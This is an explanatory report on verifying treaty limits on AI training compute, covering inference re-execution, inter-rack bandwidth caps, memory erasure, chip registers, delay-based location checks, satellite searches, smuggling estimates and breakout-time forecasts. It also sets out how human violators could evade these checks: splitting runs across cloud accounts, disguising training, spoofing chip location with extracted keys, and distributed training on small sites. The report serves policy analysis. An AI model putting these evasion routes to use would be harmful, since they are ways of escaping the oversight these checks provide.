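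Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design doesn't cover guarding the building against secret transmitters or repeating the recorded work exactly. It aims to stop the results of a hidden run from getting out, but it doesn't prevent the run itself, which a training limit would forbid. Recorders on the cables between chips would come closer to showing what the chips computed, but Baker and colleagues consider analysing that traffic an open research problem.

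### Re-executing inference, and work done twice

An inspector can use recorded traffic to check the inference entry in the balance. The operator declares which model it is serving. The inspector picks recorded requests at random, has them rerun through the declared model on a trusted cluster, and checks whether the replies match the recorded ones. Model output is usually partly random, so the operator also has to supply the random seeds. Rounding differences between chips cause mismatches here, as they do in training.

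*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal review based on about a week's research, estimates that about 1% of outputs in current prototypes are unexplained. An undeclared model could produce that share of outputs without arousing suspicion.

A matching reply shows which model produced it but not what else the chips did that day. The inspector can measure how much computing time the sampled requests take, scale this up to all the recorded traffic, and compare the result with the site's capacity. The review concludes that this check would have to account for more than 95% of the computation to slow secret training substantially. Accounting for 95% is far too little to enforce a training limit, because the remaining 5% at the example site is 5×10^24 FLOP a month.

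Repeated operations make compute accounting harder, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate problem. An honest operator often does the same work twice, for example after a crash, when the chips have to repeat everything since the last checkpoint. Re-execution can confirm that a result is right, but not that the chips computed it twice. An operator could save the first result, report the computation a second time and use the chips for something else. If 5% of the declared inference in the example consisted of these false repeats, they would hide about 2×10^24 FLOP of other work a month, as much as the unexplained remainder.

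Reusing stored results causes a similar error, even when the operator is honest. Many services store intermediate results for prompts that begin with the same text, so they do less computation than a complete re-run suggests. An inspector who counts every request as if it were computed in full will include work that never took place. A cautious rule would count each distinct calculation once and treat repeats as unaccounted for until the operator explains them. Honest operators would then have to keep detailed records of crashes and stored results.

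### Limits on communication between chips

A treaty could also make large training runs impractical by capping the rate at which data passes between server racks. In conventional training, groups of chips exchange large amounts of data after every step, while a chip serving customers mostly receives and sends text. A simple device on each cable can check the rate without reading the contents, so this cap is easier to verify than a rule about what the chips compute.

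According to the same review, high-speed links between racks carry about 400 GB per second. Replacing them with ordinary cables would reduce this to around 100 MB per second. Based on Google's traffic in late 2025, a rack with 100 H100-equivalents needs about 20 KB per second for incoming text, so a limit of 100 KB per second would leave enough for text services but not for video.

Suppose each rack holds a copy of a model with 400 billion parameters and sends 800 GB after every update. For 10,000 updates, the communication alone would take this long:

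| Data rate per rack | Conventional training | With 1,000 times less data | With 100,000 times less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 GB per second | 6 hours | 20 seconds | Under a second |
| 100 MB per second | 2.5 years | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 KB per second | 2,500 years | 2.5 years | 9 days |

The last two columns are the reason for doubt. The review estimates that training on separate groups of chips and only occasionally merging their results cuts communication at least 1,000-fold, and that compressing the updates cuts it by another factor of 100. It's uncertain whether a frontier run could combine both savings without harming the model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites experiments with about 500 times less communication, but these used only four servers and models of at most a billion parameters. Methods for training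 across distant sites would weaken the rule in the same way.

Reinforcement learning is less affected because so much of it is inference, which the rule has to allow. The review therefore concludes that current prototypes would probably slow training very little. It suggests that any one of three stricter measures might delay developers by at least a year: accounting for more than 95% of computation, reducing unexplained outputs below 0.01%, or erasing memory every few minutes. This estimate does not cover the case where AI systems can by then invent new training methods quickly. These are one person's rough estimates, and nobody had built a system that met any of the three thresholds. A later note in the review gives a more optimistic view of developing such measures at short notice.

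A limit on communication between racks also does not constrain a run that fits inside one rack. At 50% utilisation, a rack of 100 H100-equivalents would take about 23 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, 230 days to reach 10^24, and more than six years to reach 10^25. Communication limits are therefore much better suited to the higher proposed training limits.

### Filling and erasing memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere, so the inspector can order the chips to fill their memory with random-looking data, which both sides can generate from a shared seed. The inspector then asks for randomly chosen pieces of the data. Generating a piece takes time, so a chip that answers immediately must already have had it in memory. If the data fill the memory completely, there is no room for anything else. The operator then reloads the declared model and resumes work.

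The check has to cover almost every byte. In the review's example, 100 chips have 19,200 GB of memory in total, and a hidden model might occupy 1 GB, or 0.005% of it. By the sampling formula used for training segments, an inspector would need to request about 46,000 random pieces for a 90% chance that at least one falls within that 1 GB. The inspector also needs to know every place where a server can store data, including memory that only the server's built-in software can reach. This may be impractical, according to the review.

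A less disruptive version checks that the declared work needs nearly all the memory in use. Neither version shows what the chips compute between checks, but a secret run loses its progress at every erasure unless the operator can reload the model from outside. This makes both versions a useful addition to a communication limit, since at 100 KB per second even a 3 GB model takes more than eight hours to reload.

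### One run split across several accounts

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, and a customer can divide a forbidden run into permitted pieces. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting threshold. The customer might train in stages, switching accounts between stages and continuing from the previous stage's weights, or train on several accounts at once and combine the results. The customer might also disguise the training as other work.

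Seferis and Fist argue that providers could probably detect all of these. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. These companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, without looking at code or training data. They also verify customers' identities for billing. If they reported large jobs to a common register under coded customer names, the register's operator could add up each customer's jobs.

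A customer who splits a training run across several identities is harder to detect. Training in stages requires moving the partly trained weights from one job to the next, so a large transfer out of one account followed by a similar transfer into another would be one sign. Accounts that train together have to exchange updates regularly, which would be another. These patterns would justify questions, but customers also move large files for ordinary reasons.

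Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and they count detection as successful if avoiding it would make the developer take three years or more. They don't claim that providers could stop every such run. A treaty that forbids these runs at any speed would need a stricter test.

Their approach also depends on recognising training. Rahman and Tajdari point out that adding up a customer's training jobs is useless if the customer can disguise them as other work. The approach assumes that providers are honest too, which is reasonable when a company is hiding a run from its own government. But a government that breaks a treaty could order its cloud companies to leave the run out of their reports. An inspector would then have to know that the site exists and rely on instruments there.

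## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can't put instruments in a data centre they don't know about. They can look for undeclared sites by tracking chips from the factories that make them or by searching for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten defined three sub-problems: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding hidden capacity. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals by sub-problem and found that most attention goes to sites already under monitoring. If finer measures fail for monitored sites or new chips, cruder ones remain. Inspectors can have a site's power cut off, and governments can halt the few factories that make advanced chips. Hidden capacity has no such remedy, because inspectors can't have the power cut off at a site they haven't found.

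### Following a chip from the factory

A chip register can start with the manufacturers, because so few firms make advanced chips, memory and lithography machines. TSMC makes nearly all the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips will remain infeasible for some years because such plants are too large and complex. If a limit were low enough to break with simpler chips, a secret factory would be more plausible, though still easier to find than the small data centre it supplied.

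A register would follow each chip through five stages:

1. The factory reports every processor it makes.
2. After testing and packaging, the register records the chip's serial number.
3. Each seller reports the new owner.
4. The data centre confirms that the chip has arrived, and inspectors check a sample.
5. The owner reports when a chip fails or goes out of use.

Sales are the hardest stage to follow. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy chips directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others buy from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and spread around the world. Under current US law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller means to divert them. A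 treaty would need every participating government to make its resellers report.

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways of checking where chips are, but they rate them for US export controls, where a check is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. A treaty between rival states needs checks that do more than make smuggling more expensive.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
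| Tracing export documents | Low | Documents can be false, and the trail weakens after resale |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | The video may not be genuine |
| Inspection on site | High | Expensive, so best kept for the riskiest cases |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | High, but new | Needs a complete register and staff to examine the chips |
| Measuring signal delay | High, but new | Works only once a chip is installed and online |

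Inspectors can be deceived even when they visit a site. According to a 2026 US indictment, three men affiliated with Super Micro passed off other equipment as servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the hardware works and, where they can, to have a running chip prove its identity cryptographically.

In a random recall, the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chosen chip to a nearby embassy or similar office. Meeting that deadline would suggest that the chip was already in the country. Owners already remove chips for repair. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement.

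That small percentage makes compliance with a strict limit hard to verify. In a register of 20 million chips, it would mean 90,000 replacements a year, whereas only 63 H100s are needed to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year at 50% utilisation. Inspectors would have to see failed chips destroyed, or they couldn't tell ordinary scrap from a violation.

The limit also determines how many chips to sample. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to check about 718,000 of the 20 million chips to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of 63 missing chips. If 63,000 were missing, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, they would need to check only 731.

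### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a message quickly. Many recent AI chips contain a unique secret key. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable challenge. The chip signs it with the key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

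distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 150 km between the landmark and the chip. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because it may come from a distant chip or a congested network.

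Using several landmarks together narrows the area where a chip could be. In a test on a rented chip, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) accepted the true location and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones around the world. The other two false locations were also consistent with the measured times.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. Satellite navigation is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but its signals are easy to fake and may not reach a chip inside a data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) estimates that delay-based methods would give country-level precision in most cases and much better precision with a landmark nearby. A treaty could therefore require a landmark next to each declared data centre, so that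 delay measurements could confirm that a chip was still there.

The cost is small. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and The Decoder reports that Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Industry groups had called its tracking requirements burdensome, and foreign customers may distrust chips that report to an American company. China would probably object to landmarks run by Nvidia for the same reason, so the parties to a treaty would have to run them jointly.

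All of this relies on the secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A capable adversary can also interfere with the timing or a landmark. IAPS concludes that delay checks combined with a central register would probably deter most non-state cheats, but states are the main concern for a treaty.

The method provides no information about chips between the factory and the data centre, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond. Once a chip has been online, a failure to respond is still useful information. If thousands of chips at one site stop responding, inspectors know which owner to visit.

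### How much of today's stock has a known owner

No government keeps such a register. The nearest substitute is a public estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

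Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI assigns 1.12 million to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* traces chips through company accounts, without checking serial numbers, so its tracing establishes less than a treaty register would. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It then runs a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain quantities, and reports the median.

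The estimate also covers only who owns the chips, not where they are or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and a company based in one country may build data centres in another. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server builder, so weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. The total excludes unsold stock, and smuggled chips aren't counted in the Chinese share.

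A real register is more practical than these gaps suggest because a few companies own most of the computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the counted capacity at the end of 2025. Inspectors could cover most of the world's stock by auditing these five companies, but the chips of most concern would be held by others.

### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

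Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. A smuggled chip has to leave legal trade and then reach a buyer, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at each end and combined the results.

On the export side, allegations collected from indictments and news reports add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that total comes from two cases, the Super Micro indictment and the allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Like a shortfall of plutonium in a plant's records, the gap of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it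 doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. (A note in the same report gives the upper figure as 60%.) The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other assumption. If all 282,000 chips in the allegations had been smuggled, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. After the reductions for false or exaggerated allegations, the median estimate is 530,000.

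To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and, for most of the period, sales of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. It then raised the result to account for the smuggled chips that bypass these sellers, which it estimates at about 18% of the total. The median estimate is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

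The final figure averages the two simulations, with more weight on the export side. Averaging narrows the interval and, as Epoch AI explains, raises the median. The resulting interval is probably too narrow, because the evidence for both methods includes some of the same cases. Two other estimates are similar, including a ChinaTalk analyst's cumulative figure of 452,000. But that estimate and Epoch AI's resale model both build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

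Working together at 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 2.3×10^25 FLOP a day and pass the strictest proposed limit in a little over an hour. In one place, they would form one of the five largest known AI data centres. But they belong to many different buyers and range from old A100s to recent B200s. Ordinary training would also require them to exchange data after every step. Scattered chips would have to do this over internet connections, which are typically thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

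A low limit removes much of this protection, because a violator needs only a small part of the chip stock to exceed it. About 760 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a month at 50% utilisation, and some reported smuggled orders were larger.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

Epoch AI also looks for data centres by searching satellite images, building permits and other public documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Cooling equipment is the best clue, because AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment has to extend outside the building or onto the roof. The researchers count and measure the fans to estimate the cooling capacity, then use that estimate to work out the power use and the number of chips. The cooling estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

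By November 2025 this work had located about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of power for computing equipment. The largest by capacity, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The owners of these sites weren't trying to hide them, and Epoch AI still warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be before the signs disappear. The times in this table assume 50% utilisation.

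| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 56 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
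| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 8 months | 6 years | 630 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the US, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, but only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres do, so a row of towers on a small building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

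Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, though the estimate probably misses some. An inspector could examine that many, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 100 kW, and the United States alone has millions of businesses with comparable demand.

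Other methods don't fill the gap. Internet monitoring reveals little because the heavy data traffic of training stays inside the site. Vibration and sound sensors can help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they don't suit a broad search. Aircraft see more detail than satellites but need permission to fly over. Satellites are the only one of these methods that a government can use widely without the other side's help.

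Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the smallest detectable data centre has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide it. If someone is actively hiding data centres, they say, inspectors can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The 10 MW figure is based on a single open-source program, Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier, which looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true detection floor could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may do better. A detection floor is also of little use without a false alarm rate. If a program wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search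 of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

Even on these figures, satellites can't confirm compliance with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a site one-hundredth the size of the floor could reach it in eight months. They are more useful for a limit of 10^27, because an unconcealed site just below the floor would need more than six years to reach it. But a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could also reach 10^27 in eight months, so a government that expects deliberate cheating can't rely on satellites alone under any of the proposed limits.

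### Training spread over distant sites

The detection floor is based on the assumption that a violator needs one large site. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines whether many small sites connected over the internet could do the same work. In the methods he considers, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites only occasionally exchange and average compressed summaries of how their copies have changed.

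Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator in which the violator faces difficult conditions. No site can have more than 16 H100-equivalents, the ceiling for unmonitored clusters in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, while the authorities search for them. Other assumptions favour the violator, who has plenty of money and enough fresh training data, and whose sites all finish each round at the same time.

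The run may last 740 days. This figure comes from the argument that a very long run is pointless if a later one, with better chips, better algorithms and more money, would overtake it. At today's rates of progress, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow progress enough to raise this to two years. A treaty that slows the field would therefore also give violators more time.

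Splitting up the work wastes computation in several ways:

- Exchanging results less often costs 2–10%.
- Compressing the exchanged data costs about 1%.
- Averaging copies that have drifted apart costs between 10% and 85%, usually the largest loss.
- If one model is spread across several sites, compressing the data that passes between its parts adds a further loss.

A small site also has limited memory, so the violator may have to train a smaller model for much longer than is efficient. Rahman adjusts for this separately by calculating how much computation a single well-designed cluster would need to train an equally good model.

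| Target, after losses from splitting the work | Share of operations that remains useful | Equivalent in one efficient cluster | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 80% | 1.3×10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 37% | 6.4×10^24 FLOP | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39% | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

(The simulated run in the first row overshoots its target slightly.)

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold and produce models as capable as today's best, using only hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. His figures support the claim about low thresholds much better than the claim about capability. The training run in the third row costs over 120 times as much as the one in the second, but is equivalent to only about three times as much efficient computation. This efficient equivalent is roughly Epoch AI's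 estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about a third of its estimate for GPT-5. Rahman argues that his adjustment is too harsh on models trained somewhat longer than is efficient, since developers often do this to make a model cheaper to use. But the model in the third row trains on 51 times the efficient amount of data.

No detailed rebuttal seems to have been published yet, and Rahman raises the main objections himself. He fitted his formulas to experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. His larger scenarios extend them to models 10 to 300 times that size and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the strictest proposed limit, and in some respects performed better than the simulator had predicted. Breaking that limit this way therefore looks realistic now, while the case for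 a run of 10^26 FLOP still rests on extrapolation.

A second objection is that a two-year training run gives investigators many chances to notice something, and every additional site needs equipment, staff and maintenance. Rahman accepts this but finds that six-month runs would still pass the relevant thresholds. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic about detection, but only where cloud companies report honestly.

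Rahman's proposed remedies rely on the chip register. Distributed training wastes computation, so it needs more chips than training in a single cluster, and a larger number of chips is harder to keep off the register. He rates a register with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help very little, since training needs no more traffic than many households use.

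Rahman would also add a memory ceiling of 1,280 GB, the amount in sixteen H100s, to the definition of a cluster that has to be registered. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts only speed, but some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site below its speed ceiling can hold a much larger model than the drafters intended. By his estimate, with the memory ceiling a violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

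Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training can spread one run across many sites. If every new chip is registered, a hidden stock can't grow after the agreement begins, and inspectors only have to search for chips that were already missing by then. These are also the hardest to deal with. Many older models can't support location checks, and Rahman notes that training methods can now combine different types of chip, so old unregistered hardware could contribute to a run for as long as it works.

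## Estimating the time from a permitted to a dangerous capability

Chip registers and satellite searches will always miss some hardware, so governments also need to estimate the AI breakout time, which is the time from the start of a violation to an agreed dangerous capability. This estimate is a forecast, since no instrument can measure breakout time directly. Negotiators can use it to choose limits that would give them the warning time they want. Limits on Iran's uranium and centrifuges were chosen this way, to keep a bomb about a year away.

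### Setting the limit by time

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before a US–China summit, applies this idea to a pause in AI development. It would set the limit at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. It counts two capabilities as dangerous: improving AI systems without human help, known as recursive self-improvement, and enabling attacks with biological weapons. The proposal aims for a true breakout time of at least a year, so that slow institutions can act, and allows for the estimate to be wrong by about a factor of three. With an error that large, an estimated three years could really be one year, and an estimated one year could be four months.

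The main argument for choosing the limit this way is that AI models help build their successors. Researchers with a better model write code and test ideas faster, so each advance shortens the next step. Uranium is different, because having half the material for a bomb doesn't make the other half quicker to enrich.

Suppose the path to a dangerous capability has five steps, the first takes 24 months, and each later step takes 30% less time than the one before. The steps then take about 24, 17, 12, 8 and 6 months. A pause after four steps leaves a breakout time of six months, a pause after three leaves 14 months, and a pause after two leaves 26. To get two years' warning, the treaty would have to stop development after two steps, even though models at the next two steps are not yet dangerous.

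Negotiators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by letting each party hold fewer chips. Under the proposal, these limits are partly interchangeable, so a treaty that permits a stronger model might compensate by halving the number of chips. The treaty's authority would also adjust both limits over time. It could order developers to delete the strongest permitted models if someone leaked a more efficient algorithm, or lower the cap on chips if someone openly released a forbidden model.

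The two-year target is hard to reach now. The author believes that recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at current rates of progress, and suggests deleting the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. But openly released models are only six to eight months behind, and nobody can recall those. On these figures, deleting every closed model would raise the breakout time to between 18 and 32 months. It would reach two years only if the more hopeful forecasts are right, and limits on chips would have to make up any shortfall. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a developer has kept no copy of the deleted weights.

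### The four parts of a breakout time

The estimate is easier to examine as a sum:

breakout time = time to assemble chips + time to develop methods + time to train + time to adapt the model

Assembling chips includes finding a building and enough electricity. This step takes no time if the violator hid a working cluster before the agreement began. Developing methods means designing the model, preparing the data, and testing ideas in small runs. Adaptation covers post-training, connecting the model to tools, and checking that it can do what the violator wants.

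Only the training time follows from a formula, the hardware formula solved for time. Suppose a violator has 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation. Together they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^18 FLOP/s,

so they need 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10^26 FLOP. They need 29 days for 10^25 FLOP and about three days for 10^24. The table puts these training times into the sum, with assumed figures for everything else.

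| Part | Violator starts from nothing | Chips and methods ready | Chips and methods ready, and 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble chips | 90 days | 0 | 0 |
| Develop methods | 180 days | 0 | 0 |
| Train | 290 days | 290 days | 29 days |
| Adapt | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Breakout time | 620 days | 350 days | 89 days |

Adding up the time for each step overstates the breakout time if the violator can do some steps in parallel, for example by testing methods while more chips arrive. Inspectors should probably start by assuming that the chips and methods are ready. The IAEA's conversion times are based on a similar assumption.

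### Comparing it with the time to detect and respond

A breakout time is long enough if inspectors can detect the violation and governments can stop it before the violator finishes. Suppose investigators need 60 days to confirm a suspicion and governments need another 180 to act, for a total of 240 days. Inspections occur every 90 days, and each has a 50% chance of revealing the violation. In the worst case, the violation begins just after an inspection.

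If the violator starts from nothing, inspectors have 380 days to raise an alarm in time. They make four inspections in that period, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^4, or 94%. If the violator already has the chips and methods ready, inspectors have only 110 days and make one inspection, so the chance falls to 50%. They would have to inspect every 27 days to bring it back to 94%.

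If the breakout time is 89 days, no inspection schedule helps, because the response alone takes longer than that. The treaty would have to reduce the number of chips a violator can hide. With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 290 days again. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is far too small for satellite searches to detect.

These figures are based on the assumption that each inspection is an independent chance to find the project. But a method that misses a well-hidden site once will probably miss it again for the same reason, so repeating it raises the chance of detection less than the formula suggests. Combining different methods, such as staff interviews and audits of chip sales, helps more.

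### How slow would a hidden project be?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, makes the most detailed published attempt to estimate an AI breakout time. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the idea is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

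The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates with 80% confidence that, if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of the deal. This assumes that both the Chinese diversion and the American effort to prevent it are competent. The estimate counts only chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, so American officials might still have grounds for suspicion.

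In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the two governments would locate about 98.5% of existing chips. If China used the remaining 1.5% for a secret military project, he writes, it would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate, and to gain a decisive advantage from it. This is one reason he wants the agreement to achieve its aims within a decade or two.

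The number of H100-equivalents these percentages represent depends on the size of the world's stock. Applied to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, they give 20,000 to 280,000. In the scenario, the stock is about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the same percentages give 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. The secret project in the scenario has about 500,000.

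A project of that size would not be slow at training. At 40% utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, in 58 days. The group expects the project to be slow for three other reasons:

- Research also needs chips, for experiments. In the scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents are doing AI research openly, 200 times as many as the secret project has.
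- Plan A makes AI more capable mainly by adding chips and holds back better algorithms. A secret project can copy a leaked algorithm but can't copy a data centre.
- Sudden large improvements that work on much less computation than frontier models use have been rare.

The decade is therefore mostly time to develop methods, the part of the sum that inspectors can measure least.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive this time is to the number of hidden chips. Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. This calculation assumes that the same relation holds for smaller projects and that a leading developer would need one year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million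 H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, or at most about 8% each on average. If leading developers keep that share, the hidden projects compare with them as follows.

| Hidden share of world stock | H100-equivalents in 2029 | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to complete an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 145 days | 22 years |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 58 days | 12 years |
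| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 19 days | 5 years |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 10 days | 3.5 years |

The calculation roughly reproduces the ten-year figure for the project in the scenario, but not for a project at the top of the group's own range. If a leading developer needed three years instead of one, every figure in the last column would triple. Because the forecast depends so heavily on this assumption, it is a weak basis for promising any government ten years of safety.

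Another reason to doubt the 1.4% is that Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China is about 3% of the world's stock, twice as high, and even the low end of its interval is slightly above 1.4%. The two figures measure different things, since smuggled chips have many owners and a search might recover most of them. But the AI Futures Project's range can be right only if that search succeeds, or if the world's stock grows so much that today's missing chips become a negligible share of it.

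Readers of the scenario disagree most about algorithms. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader expects researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would restrict what they may publish. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to succeed without large amounts of computation. A third objection is that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could still run it without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would keep the method from other groups but wouldn't lengthen the breakout time of the two governments that matter most.

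### Chips that the agreement permits

A violator can use chips it already operates legally instead of hidden ones, so assembling them takes almost no time. If the 4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate for three developers worked as one cluster at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in about a week.

Plan A would make this problem much larger, because it pauses software progress just before an intelligence explosion while the number of chips keeps growing. By Davidson's reading of the scenario in an essay for Forethought, the world's computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the extra chips would take about two weeks in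 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A violator would therefore also need less time to develop methods, because it could start with all the published algorithms that the consortium had banned.

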